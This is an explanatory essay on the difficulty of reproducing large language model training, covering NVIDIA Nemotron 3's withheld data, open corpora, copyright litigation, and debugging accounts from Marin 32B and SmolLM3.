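NVIDIA published metadata for a collection of 747.4 billion tokens of source code from GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, and left users to fetch the files. This form of release falls between a list of addresses and a description of the data. *Constructing a Frontier Code Pretraining Dataset for Fun and Profit*, a blog post, gives a first-hand account of trying to fetch the files.

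The metadata has about 623 million rows. Each gives a repository's name, a file path and the first seven characters of a commit hash, which identifies one saved version of the repository. Downloading from GitHub was impractical because the site limits the rate of requests. The rows are also ambiguous. GitHub lets a new user claim an abandoned name after 90 days, so one repository name can refer to different projects over time. Seven hexadecimal characters allow about 268 million combinations (16⁷), while Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, holds about 5 billion commits, so the average prefix matches around 19 of them.

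The blogger used Software Heritage to get around both problems. The blogger scanned all its commits for those with a matching prefix, then traced each match back to its repository to find the right one. This took about an hour. Following the file paths was much harder. The direct method made about five disk reads per second and would have taken a month, so the blogger instead made a single pass through a four-terabyte file of names, which took less than a day.

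The path search resolved about 99.99 percent of the rows it reached, not counting any rows lost earlier. It produces only file hashes, so somebody must still download the files. The job needed one to two terabytes of memory. The blogger released the code but could not release the recovered identifiers, because NVIDIA's licence forbids it. Every other team therefore has to repeat the search.

### Nemotron 3 without a fifth of its data

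The code collection is part of the training data for Nemotron 3, a family of three models named Nano, Super and Ultra. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company promised to release the weights, software, recipes and "all data for which we hold redistribution rights". That condition excludes a lot of data. NVIDIA's pretraining guides for Super and Ultra, both titled *Stage 0*, list the same four missing categories. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on the largest model, gives more precise shares.

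| Category without open text | Share of Super's mixture | Share of Ultra's mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | About 14% | 14.0% |
| Code from web pages | About 2% | 2.1% |
| Academic text | About 2% | 1.6% |
| Crawl++ | About 2% | 1.4% |
| **Total** | **About 20%** | **19.1%** |

By volume, the gap is larger than a fifth. Super trained on 25 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA estimates that the released datasets hold 8 to 10 trillion. The guide lists this as 40 to 50 percent of the total, but it is 32 to 40 percent. Repetition may explain much of the difference between the two measures. Categories with open data supplied about 20 trillion of the 25 trillion tokens, so either the model trained on the released text two to two and a half times on average, or some of the text in those categories is also unpublished.

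In the first phase of Ultra's pretraining, source code, code from web pages and example answers to coding tasks made up 20 percent of the mixture. If a team drops the missing categories and scales up the rest, only the example answers remain of these three. They come to less than 5 percent of the new mixture, roughly a quarter of the intended share of code, while all the other remaining categories grow by about 24 percent.

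NVIDIA advises users to supply their own data for the missing categories and to adjust the number of training updates. Super's original run took about 993,000 updates, each using 3,072 sequences of 8,192 tokens (about 25.2 million tokens). One pass through the released data takes only 318,000 to 397,000 updates, so matching the original length would require 2.5 to 3.1 passes.

When the team changes the number of updates, it also has to rescale the settings that depend on it, such as when the data mixture changes and how long the learning rate decays. NVIDIA switched to a higher-quality mixture after 20 trillion tokens and lowered the learning rate over the last 5 trillion. A run of 8 to 10 trillion tokens would never reach the switch, and a decay lasting 5 trillion tokens would fill at least half the run instead of a fifth.

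The published results also can't be used to check whether a reproduction is correct. Code is usually easier to predict than prose, so a model that sees less of it will probably show a higher average loss even if the training program is correct. A low score on a programming test could come from a bug or from the lack of code in the training data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super Training Recipe* warns that results will differ from those in the technical report, and recommends the recipe as a reference implementation for people with their own data. However, the company writes in the abstract of the Ultra report that it is releasing the checkpoints "along with the training data and recipe", so someone who read only the abstract would expect to be able to rebuild the model.

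### Openly licensed text and opt-outs

Developers can avoid such gaps by choosing text they are allowed to redistribute. Common Corpus, which Langlais and colleagues assembled at the French company PleIAs, contains about two trillion tokens of text and code that are out of copyright or under open licences. The text includes government documents, old books and newspapers, and scientific papers. Every document has a licence label, and most have a source address, so a developer who distrusts one licence can remove the documents under it and report exactly which ones were removed. Common Pile follows similar rules and has about one trillion tokens, all in English. It includes web pages from Common Crawl that carry a Creative Commons licence.

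Langlais and colleagues trained two small models on Common Corpus and found that they performed about as well as other models of their size. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what a large developer would lose by training only on Common Corpus. Recent models such as DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3 trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, and matching that would take 7 to 18 passes through Common Corpus. The team also found that under 2 percent of the pages from the 1,000 largest web domains in FineWeb, a popular web dataset, overlapped with Common Corpus. A model trained on Common Corpus alone would therefore learn from much less of the everyday web and many more scanned documents, in which the team had to correct text-recognition errors.

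The Swiss developers of Apertus took a middle course, using ordinary web crawls but applying opt-outs retroactively. A site's owner can list crawlers to block in its robots.txt file. If a site had blocked AI crawlers by the time the developers checked, they also removed its pages from older snapshots, made when the site still allowed crawling. Rebuilding the dataset therefore requires the opt-out list from the original date, since today's list would remove different pages. As with C4, the loss in quality may be greater than the loss in tokens if the best sources are the most likely to opt out.

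### Post-training data

Developers share even less of what they use after pretraining. Ai2 publishes its post-training datasets, and NVIDIA has released a large collection for Nemotron 3, but another team would need more than the text to reproduce the training.

Publishing text alone would not let outsiders reproduce the post-training of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models, for tasks such as software engineering, search and office work, and used them as teachers. The main model wrote its own answers, and the teachers guided it token by token. That guidance depends on what the main model writes and on the teachers' weights. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra Training Recipe*, outsiders cannot reconstruct the whole process because the teacher checkpoints are not public, so the recipe offers a simplified single pass instead. NVIDIA also left Ultra's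 training on very long documents out of the recipe because 46 percent of the data for that stage is not open.

Examples of tool use can be difficult to regenerate even when every model involved is public. For some of Ultra's search training, a teacher model answered questions using Tavily, a live search engine, so anyone who repeats this will get different search results. NVIDIA also used OpenResearcher, a public dataset whose makers ran the teacher against a fixed local index of 15 million web documents. Another team can repeat those searches as long as the index remains available. NVIDIA kept only the examples whose sources it had cleared for commercial use, so a rebuild from the full public dataset would include examples that Ultra was not trained on.

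### Copyright as a reason for secrecy

Recht blames copyright for the turn to secrecy, arguing that developers trained on data they had acquired illegally. Developers maintain that the training was fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Recht argues that they cannot believe their own claim, because they refuse to disclose what data they used.

US courts have not settled whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. Two federal judges in California ruled on the question in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. Meta won the other case, *Kadrey v. Meta*. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, both decisions depended on the evidence in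 the case, so later courts could rule differently on different facts. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026.

An appeals court reached the opposite result on 29 September 2026, in a case about a different kind of product. Ross Intelligence, a legal-research start-up, had trained its system on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held for the Third Circuit that copyright protects the headnotes and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

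Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges explicitly said the case did not concern generative AI, but that copyright lawyers expect the reasoning to be tested soon in cases that do. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026), writing for the rightsholders' group Copyright Alliance, sees the ruling as a warning to chatbot makers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

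The largest pending case is in New York, where the Third Circuit's decision is not binding. It combines lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft by authors, *The New York Times* and others. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and that OpenAI quotes the US government's brief, among others, to support its position.

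Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that training is a highly transformative use of the works and that nobody could license content on the scale of the internet. In another brief, the Copyright Alliance (2026) replies that strong markets for such licences already exist, and that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against a developer.

Recht is too quick to infer a bad conscience from secrecy. A company may want to avoid a lawsuit even if it expects to win, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one even though the judge had found its training lawful. Even if training on books is fair use, publishing them is not automatically permitted, because a developer who puts them online for anyone to download is making copies for a new purpose and needs a separate justification. The most open developers can therefore face the greatest legal risk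 from the same text.

A developer can disclose its sources without copying them by publishing a list of titles, addresses and hashes. Researchers could then check whether a particular work or test question was in the training data. But the list would also give potential plaintiffs evidence, and turning it back into a dataset may be very expensive, as the Nemotron code shows. Using openly licensed text avoids both problems but reduces quality, and nobody has measured by how much at the scale of the leading models.

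### Competition, privacy and misuse

OpenAI cited competition as one reason for withholding the details of GPT-4. Data is worth protecting from competitors because it is expensive to produce and a good dataset can quickly give a developer an advantage. Langlais and colleagues count collecting and filtering data among the main costs of making a model. In one NVIDIA experiment, training a model on 100 billion more tokens from a mixture that included new legal datasets raised its average score on a legal benchmark from 64.6 to 74.7.

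NVIDIA then published those datasets, which suggests that secrecy is not always good business. Recht adds that open projects lack computing power more than data. If so, a published dataset gives most rivals little, because they cannot afford the training run. This argument is weakest for rivals who can afford it. NVIDIA also sells the chips on which others train, so it gains when more people build models. A company whose income comes from access to its own model has no such gain to offset the help it gives rivals.

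Privacy is a better reason for withholding some text. Web pages contain names, addresses and medical details, and chatbot conversations can be more intimate still. Langlais and colleagues remove personal information from Common Corpus before release, but such filters miss things, and a developer cannot recall a file once others have copied it. However, withholding a dataset protects people only from those who would read it. The model may still repeat what it learned, and outsiders cannot search the data for the source. Because LAION's dataset was published, researchers could find the abuse material in it and the maintainers could then remove it.

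One argument against publishing is that a full recipe would help someone build a dangerous model or undo the original model's safeguards. One reply is that an attacker can retrain public weights for a tiny fraction of the cost of starting again, so the pretraining data adds little. Recht also expects that outsiders who could inspect a fully open model would learn how to deploy it safely. These replies are stronger for bulk web text than for specialised data. A small set of examples that teaches a model to attack computer systems costs little to use and could be dangerous by itself. A developer could withhold that set and publish the rest, provided it states how much data is missing and what scores a model rebuilt without it should reach.

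### Are only two developers committed to openness?

In October 2026 Recht wrote that Ai2 and Marin, a project that develops language models in public, were the only initiatives that Recht knew of that were committed to publishing everything. Recht called NVIDIA open "to some extent", which fits the fact that its recipe lacks a fifth of the training mixture.

Recht's count is too low if it is meant to cover all open releases, because the developers of Apertus, K2-V2 and K2 Horizon have published training data too. But Recht's claim is about commitment, and a single release is weak evidence of that. Ai2 has the stronger record, having published complete data for two successive generations. The K2 developers have also published data for two generations, but less completely the second time.

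Recht also credits Marin, Ai2 and NVIDIA with promising ways to build datasets "without theft and copyright violations". For Ai2, that depends on whether one counts training on ordinary web pages as either. Most of Olmo 3's pretraining text came from Common Crawl, and Langlais and colleagues point out that most web pages carry too little information to show whether they are openly licensed. By their standard, Common Corpus and Common Pile are open data, but the data behind the best-documented models is not. Their comparison of datasets does not count Dolma, an earlier Ai2 collection, as open, even though anyone can download it.

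## Writing the recipe: playbooks, logbooks and retrospectives

With a model's data, code and configuration files, another team can start to retrain it. But the files contain only the developers' final choices, not why they made them, what else they tried, or how to recognise a fault. Some developers now write this down in logbooks, retrospectives and playbooks. A logbook is a series of dated notes that engineers keep during a run. A retrospective describes a single run, with its phases, faults and repairs. A playbook is a long practical guide to training that draws on many runs, including failed ones.

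### What papers leave out

In Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a team that trained a small language model complains that papers report only what worked, which makes every decision seem "obvious in hindsight". Tests that found nothing are seldom published, but Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, an index from the open project that Recht praised, includes three. The Marin team converted Wikipedia, arXiv papers and the question site Stack Exchange to Markdown, a plain text format that keeps headings and lists, and tried each source near the end of training. The conclusion each time was "No major improvement compared to control." Marin still used some of this text in the last phase of training its 32-billion-parameter model, where converted arXiv papers made up 4.5 percent of the mixture. Someone who saw only the mixture might think those papers were important.

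The order of decisions matters too. Hugging Face advises developers to start from a working set-up, test one change at a time, and keep each successful change before testing the next. A team that works this way tests each change only in combination with those it has already kept, so a later change may not help someone who skips some of the earlier ones.

Some design choices have reasons that no experiment would reveal. In *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, Dial (2026) attributes the design of Marin's largest model mainly to a deadline. The project received 768 NVIDIA GB200 chips in mid-July 2026 and wanted the best possible model by December. Every week, the team asked whether spending another week on making the program faster would produce a better model than launching the run immediately. A developer with different chips and no deadline might sensibly choose another architecture.

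A configuration file also doesn't show how close a setting is to failure. Before the launch, Dial's team tried an unusual optimizer on the embedding, the table that turns each token into numbers. At the planned learning rate, the largest spike in the embedding's gradient (the slope of the loss) was about 6 times the typical value. Raising the rate by a fifth increased that to about 60 times, and raising it by two fifths increased it to about 700. The team went back to an ordinary optimizer for the embedding. In about one run in ten, a rarer fault made the measured size of the output layer's weights collapse roughly once in 10,000 updates. The cause was faulty arithmetic in a calculation split among several chips. Someone who saw this while reproducing the model, without Dial's description, could spend weeks looking for the cause.

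Papers also tend to leave out the compute used to develop the final recipe. Hugging Face used 276,480 GPU-hours for the main training run of its SmolLM3 model and another 161,280 for ablations and debugging. A team that plans only for the main run would need 58 percent more GPU-hours if it had to repeat the ablations and debugging.

### From Meta's logbook to Hugging Face's playbooks

Meta set an early example in 2022 when it released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, together with its engineers' logbook of more than 100 pages. According to Meta's paper, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months on a cluster of 992 GPUs. The logbook describes day by day what the loss did, which machines the engineers replaced and what they changed before restarting. When the loss climbed and did not recover, the engineers usually returned to an earlier checkpoint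 and lowered the learning rate. The learning rate therefore changed irregularly during training, in a way nobody could work out from the original plan.

Logbooks show what went wrong during training, but they are hard to use because the notes on one fault are scattered among hundreds of others, and an engineer's first guess about a cause is often wrong. Hugging Face instead arranges its playbooks by topic. Its Ultra-Scale Playbook, from February 2025, explains how to spread training across many GPUs. The company ran over 4,000 experiments for it, on up to 512 GPUs, and measured each arrangement's training speed and how well it used the hardware.

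The Smol Training Playbook followed in October 2025. It covers the whole development of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face trained on 11 trillion tokens with 384 H100 GPUs. The team had to abandon its first attempt after a trillion tokens and start again.

### The bug in SmolLM3

SmolLM3 needed more memory than a single GPU had, so the team split each layer across two GPUs using tensor parallelism, which gives each GPU a slice of every weight matrix in the layer.

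After about a trillion tokens of training, SmolLM3 was behind where SmolLM2 had been at the same point, although it had better data and was nearly twice the size of SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The team discovered this by comparing SmolLM3 with old SmolLM2 checkpoints. The training charts hadn't revealed the problem, because the loss kept falling and the benchmark scores kept rising.

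The team had already tested its changes to the architecture and data, so it looked for untested differences between the two projects. The most obvious was tensor parallelism, which SmolLM2 had not needed because it fitted on one GPU. Earlier test runs with 3 billion parameters had not exposed the problem because they all used tensor parallelism. An ablation compares two runs, so it doesn't reveal a fault that harms both equally.

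The team then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's recipe twice, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The run with tensor parallelism had a higher loss and lower scores. When the team compared the weights of the two runs, it found that both GPUs in a pair were starting their random number generators from the same seed, so they had filled their slices of a matrix with the same numbers. Identical slices that receive the same input compute the same output and tend to get the same updates, which wastes part of the model's capacity.

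The repair took one line of code. Each GPU now adds its number within the group to the seed, so a pair with seed 42 uses 42 and 43. The team repeated the two small runs, confirmed that their loss curves and scores now matched, and restarted SmolLM3's training from the beginning.

People who use Hugging Face's repaired code don't need to know any of this. The account is more useful to people who write their own training programs, because they can copy the test with and without parallelism before they commit to a long run. It also matters to anyone who reimplements a published model and gets a better score than the original, because the original developers may have had a similar bug and never noticed.

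### Marin 32B: loss spikes and failed remedies

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford University in 2024, and the non-profit Open Athena now employs its full-time engineers. The project's first large model, with 8 billion parameters, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). In 2025 the project used much the same recipe to train a 32-billion-parameter model. On most days one person kept that run going, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

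The Marin team starts training early, measures as much as possible and changes the recipe during the run when the evidence supports a change. It calls this the Tootsie Roll process. The *Marin 32B Retrospective* reports that over the first 70,000 updates the loss spiked far more often than it had in the smaller model, though it recovered each time. The charts were public, and outsiders disagreed about whether the run was doomed or the spikes were acceptable.

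The team first tried to limit the damage. Spikes usually followed an update with an unusually large gradient, so it tightened gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient *g* whose length exceeds a limit *c*:

*g* ← *g* · min(1, *c* / ‖*g*‖)

Gradients in this run normally had a length of about 0.2. The team had limited gradient length to 1.0 and lowered the limit to 0.2 at update 56,400, but the spikes continued. At about update 72,200 it began shrinking any update that exceeded the recent average by more than two standard deviations. Luca Soldaini, who had worked on Ai2's OLMo models, suggested skipping such updates, and the team tried that too. These measures may have made the spikes milder but did not stop them. The team also accidentally switched off the limit on update size for several thousand updates, which may have made the problem worse.

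At update 80,000 the spikes became unmanageable. The team rebuilt the optimizer state from the last good checkpoint and restarted, which kept the run stable for a few thousand updates. Then it tried another optimizer, Muon, without fully retuning the settings, but that run also failed after a while. Since neither fix had helped for long, the team concluded that the problem lay in the model's attention layers.

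### The switch to QK-Norm

In an attention layer, the model computes a query vector *q* for the current token and a key vector *k* for each earlier one. It scores each earlier token by

*s* = *q* · *k* / √*d*

where *d* is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function then converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to one. If the queries and keys grow during training, so do the scores. One token can then take almost all of the attention, and a small change in the weights can move it abruptly to another, with a jump in the loss.

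QK-Norm divides each query and key by the typical magnitude of its entries before multiplying them, much as K2 Horizon's normalisation does elsewhere in the model. Each vector then has length √*d*, so *q* · *k* cannot exceed *d* and the score cannot exceed √*d*. Marin 32B has 5,120 numbers per token and 40 attention heads, so *d* is 128 and the limit is about 11.3. Trainable scaling factors can raise or lower this limit, but the scores can no longer grow just because the original queries and keys do.

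Marin's team added QK-Norm at update 80,000 and kept the existing weights. The team raised the learning rate gradually from zero over the next 1,000 updates. The loss jumped at the switch because the old weights had been trained without QK-Norm's rescaling. It recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or some 300 updates, and had no more spikes.

This is good evidence that QK-Norm solved the problem in this run, especially since the team had tried restarting from the same point without it. It is weaker evidence that every large model needs QK-Norm. As Marin acknowledges, Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it, so better settings might have been enough.

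### Test questions in the cache

The team trained the model for another 80,000 updates and then began midtraining, which it calls the cooldown. The first cooldown, named Bison, produced a good model except for a strangely low score on GSM8K. With the standard prompt of the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used evaluation program, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model. Its score looked much more reasonable with Ai2's prompt format.

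The cause was contamination. A bundle of mathematics data from Ai2's Dolmino collection contained a file with the GSM8K test questions. Marin's developers had changed their code to drop this file, but the run used an older copy of the dataset that was still on the cluster.

Contamination normally raises a score, but here it lowered the GSM8K score because of a difference in format. The standard GSM8K examples include marked-up calculations, such as 16−7=9 between double angle brackets, while the leaked copies did not. The model had learned the questions without the markings, so it gave the markings a very low probability when the standard prompt included them, and it apparently did worse as a result. A team that looks only for suspiciously high scores would have missed this. The format difference doesn't explain why the model also did badly on MATH, which the team had no reason to think had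 leaked.

Marin has since made its checks stricter. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that its new data pipeline deletes every document that shares 13 consecutive words with a benchmark, which removed 13.66 billion tokens for a recent training run. Such a filter would catch an unaltered copy of a test, but only if developers apply it to the files the training run reads. In Marin 32B, the correct code existed, but the run used cached data that was out of date.

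### A poor shuffle and its replacement

Near update 190,000, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on separate validation text did not change. Developers usually see such a shift after changing the data mixture, but nobody had changed it. The team suspected the shuffle, which sets the order of the training text.

Marin's program picked the text for position *x* with the formula

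*p*(*x*) = (*ax* + *b*) mod *N*

where *N* is the number of items and *a* has no common factor with *N*. This uses every item exactly once and needs no stored list, but it can mix badly. Take 1,000 documents with *a* = 7 and *b* = 0. The first batch of eight contains documents 0, 7, 14 and so on up to 49, all from the first twentieth of the collection. If the collection is sorted by source, the whole batch may come from one website.

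The team replaced the formula with a Feistel network, a method from cryptography. It writes the position in binary and cuts it into a left half *L* and a right half *R*. Each round then makes the change

(*L*, *R*) → (*R*, *L* ⊕ *F*(*R*, *key*))

Here *F* scrambles *R* using a secret number, the key, and ⊕ gives a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ. Anyone with the key can undo a round, because the round keeps *R* and they can use it to compute *F* again, so two positions never lead to the same item. After several rounds, neighbouring positions lead to widely separated items. The method still needs no stored list, so a second team can recreate the order from the code and the keys.

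For the second cooldown, named Mantis, the team went back to update 160,000, used the new shuffle and replaced the contaminated mathematics data. They also added filtered Python code from about update 174,000.

| Test | Bison | Mantis | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.7 | 69.1 | 76.4 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 10.4 | 15.3 | 12.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.3 | 42.7 | 23.8 |
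| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 82.4 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Average of 19 tests | 63.0 | 65.2 | 63.2 |

The gains are large, but these scores don't show how much each change contributed. The extra Python probably explains much of the rise in HumanEval. The better shuffle may have helped on every kind of text, since validation losses improved on all of them. Another team could separate the effects by starting from the checkpoint at update 160,000 and making one change at a time.

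The finished model had trained on 6.437 trillion tokens: 2.679 trillion before the switch to QK-Norm, 2.684 trillion after it and 1.074 trillion in Mantis. Bison used another 1.074 trillion, but the team discarded the result, so training took about 17 percent more tokens than the finished model's total. Reproducing the same model requires repeating the change of architecture at update 80,000, but a team that only wants an equally good model should use QK-Norm and the Feistel shuffle from the start.

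### How Marin documents an experiment

Marin records all its experiments as GitHub issues, which are public discussion pages attached to the code. Before a run, a researcher opens an issue that states the hypothesis, then proposes the code for the experiment. The run begins once other people have reviewed and approved the code. Anyone can watch the loss and other metrics on a public dashboard. Afterwards, the researcher adds the results to the issue.

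This procedure leaves a record of failed experiments even if nobody wants to write about them, and makes it harder to invent a hypothesis after seeing the result. However, many entries in Marin's index have no conclusion, so readers have to work out what happened from the discussion and the charts.

The amount of material is a problem too. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) says that everything needed to reproduce Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter Marin model, is public on GitHub and the chat service Discord. Feuer promised a full technical report for the following month. Outsiders will need it, since few people can reconstruct a recipe from months of chat. Open Athena has built a search tool for answering questions about Marin's records.

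### Forecasting the loss before the run

Marin also registers a forecast of the loss for its big runs. The team trains a series of small models with one recipe and fits a scaling law, a curve that relates loss to the amount of computation. It then extends the curve to the planned size and publishes the predicted loss before the large run starts. The project had already done this for the largest model in its Delphi series, which has 25 billion parameters, according to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the download page for a smaller Delphi model.

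In spring 2026 the team forecast a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. Liang (2026) gives the figure in a post on X, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. The site Backlist republished the post with a note that the run beat the forecast. Hall puts the final loss within 1 percent of the forecast, so it was between about 2.23 and 2.25. The run had no loss spikes. Dial reports an equally close result for Snowball.

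One percent is less precise than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that loss fell roughly as *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the computation. At that rate, lowering the loss by 1 percent takes about 22 percent more computation. The forecast is still accurate enough to reveal a serious fault. With a forecast for SmolLM3, Hugging Face might have noticed its seed bug from the loss alone. A second team can also repeat the smallest runs in the series and check that they fall on the published curve before paying for a large run.

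Marin's next forecast was for a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, which began training in August 2026. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes the forecast, which used runs 300 times smaller to estimate the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from many sources. Two weeks in, Hall wrote that training was going "almost boringly well". Pretraining finished on 5 November after 18 trillion tokens, nearly four weeks ahead of schedule.

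Open Athena treats the forecast as a minimum because the team planned to keep improving the model during the run, and the team did change the data mixture. Such changes are sensible if the aim is a good model, but they make the run a poorer test of the scaling law. A result better than the forecast could mean that the law was too pessimistic or that the changes helped, and a good change could hide an error in the law. Testing the law itself requires a run with a fixed recipe.

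### Papers, technical reports and playbooks

A conference paper presents a claim and the evidence for it. Closed laboratories usually publish technical reports instead, such as Microsoft's June 2026 report on MAI-Thinking-1, and the company decides what to include. Other laboratories can learn a lot about methods from a report with more detail than OpenAI's on GPT-4, but outsiders still can't check it by retraining the model.

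| | Conference paper | Closed laboratory's technical report | Playbook or retrospective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A claim and the evidence for it | What the company chooses to disclose | Settings, failures, reasons and costs |
| Review | Independent reviewers, who rarely rerun the experiments | The company's own staff | Comments from readers, sometimes during the run |
| Permanence | A fixed version in the conference's archive | A file that the company can replace | A web page that its authors can change or delete |
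| Credit | Named authors, and citations that help a career | The company, or a very long list of names | Varies, and often counts for little in academic hiring |

Credit affects whether people write recipes. A researcher could spend the month a playbook takes on a paper instead, and universities have established ways to credit papers. Hall objects to the long author lists on model reports because readers can't tell who did what. The launch note instead names the people behind the 535-billion-parameter run and their contributions. For example, Larry Dial led the model design and Will Held found most of the data. Conferences can also recognise such work, and in April 2026 ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, hosted Liang's invited talk *Marin* (2026). But invitations tend to go to a project's best-known member, so a short list of contributions like Hall's does more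 for a junior engineer.

### Objections to playbooks

The most common complaint is that nobody has reviewed these documents. Authors may misremember events or blame the wrong cause. Public comments don't replace review, as the conflicting advice about Marin's loss spikes shows.

In 2022, ICLR began to review blog posts in a separate track, now called the Blogposts Track, and it publishes the accepted posts on a conference website. One of the first, *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* by Shengyi Huang and colleagues, lists the small coding choices needed to match a popular reinforcement learning program. The format works for a post of that size, but it would be hard to find reviewers for the Smol Training Playbook, which Hugging Face considers too long to read in one sitting.

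Public logs are a better check than reviewers for many claims in a retrospective. Anyone who doubts that Marin's loss spikes stopped after update 80,000 can look at the loss curve, which a reviewer of an ordinary paper often cannot do. Logs are less help with causes, because only further experiments could show whether other settings would also have stopped the spikes.

Web pages also change and disappear. The Smol Training Playbook is dated 30 October 2025, but one passage gives "early 2026" as the time of writing, so two people who cite it may have read different texts. Feuer's evidence that Snowball's base model beats Marin 32B is a link to a page on claude.ai, which could disappear if the account that made it is deleted. Marin's forecasts appear in GitHub comments, which their authors can edit. GitHub keeps a history of edits, but a dated copy in an independent archive would be stronger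 proof that the forecasts came before the results.

Authors can fix most of this in an afternoon. Held's link points to the data code at a specific commit, so readers see the version the team used even after the code changes. Software Heritage can keep a copy of the repository in case GitHub deletes it. Zenodo, CERN's repository, stores documents and data and gives each version its own permanent identifier. Authors can deposit a PDF of a playbook there and keep updating the web page.

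The hardest problem is that readers may treat one team's experience as a general rule. Marin's team did this with its own results. Its 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial run had both trained well without QK-Norm, so the team concluded that its 32-billion-parameter model wouldn't need it either, and lost weeks of work. Hugging Face likewise warns that changes that help in small tests sometimes fail in a large run. Popular playbooks may make the problem worse, because if everyone starts from the same recipe, nobody finds out which parts were unnecessary. Authors can help by marking each piece of advice as tested, copied from elsewhere or guessed, and by giving the model size at which they tested it.

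### A template for a usable recipe

Some readers of a recipe want to repeat the original run, and others want to train a better model without repeating that run's mistakes. The authors should therefore separate what they did from what they now recommend. They should record the history during the run, while they still remember why they made each change. The examples below come from Marin 32B.

| Part | What to write | Example |
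|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | What the model is for and what the authors did not attempt | A base model for English text and code, without instruction tuning or training on long documents |
| Starting point | Whose recipe the authors began with, and every departure from it | Layer sizes from OLMo 2 32B; data and schedule from Marin 8B, with a rescaled learning rate |
| Settings for each phase | Links to the exact configuration files, data mixture and code version | Updates 160,000 to 192,000: the learning rate falls in a straight line, and 70 percent of the text comes from the pretraining mixture |
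| Changes during the run | Update number, change and reason | Update 18,500: the batch shrinks from 8,192 to 7,680 sequences, because three groups of chips are available instead of four |
| Faults | Symptom, tests, cause, repair, and how sure the authors are of the cause | The training loss shifts but the validation loss does not; probable cause, similar texts in the same batch; repair, a new shuffle |
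| Tests without a gain | What the authors tried, at what size, and the result | A restart with a rebuilt optimizer state: stable for a few thousand updates, then more spikes |
| Full cost | Computation for the final model, and for tests and discarded runs | 6.437 trillion tokens in the final model and about 1.09 trillion in discarded runs |
| Evaluation | Program, version, prompts and checkpoint | LM Evaluation Harness with its default prompts |
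| Signs of a correct rerun | Loss and scores at several points, with the variation to expect | The loss recovers within about 10 billion tokens of the switch to QK-Norm |
| Advice for next time | What the authors would change, and whether they have tested it | Use QK-Norm from the first update |
| Record | Date, version, archived copy and each person's contribution | A deposited PDF, with a link to the commit used for the run |

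## How closely two training runs can match

A good recipe doesn't guarantee that a second run will match the first. A team that trains a model again with the same data, code, configuration and seed may still get different weights, because computers round the result of each addition and don't always add numbers in the same order.

### Why the same seed can give different weights

GPUs do most of their arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Adding a small number to a large one loses some or all of the small number's digits, so the result depends on the order:

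(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0  
0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, although the exact total is zero.

Training involves many long sums. A GPU divides each sum among its cores and then combines the partial sums. Some programs use atomic addition, in which each core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes. The order of addition then depends on which cores finish first, so two runs on the same machine can differ. Models rarely need atomic addition to make predictions, but it is more common in the backward pass, which computes gradients. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, identifies the gradients of attention layers as one place where atomic addition makes results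 differ between runs.

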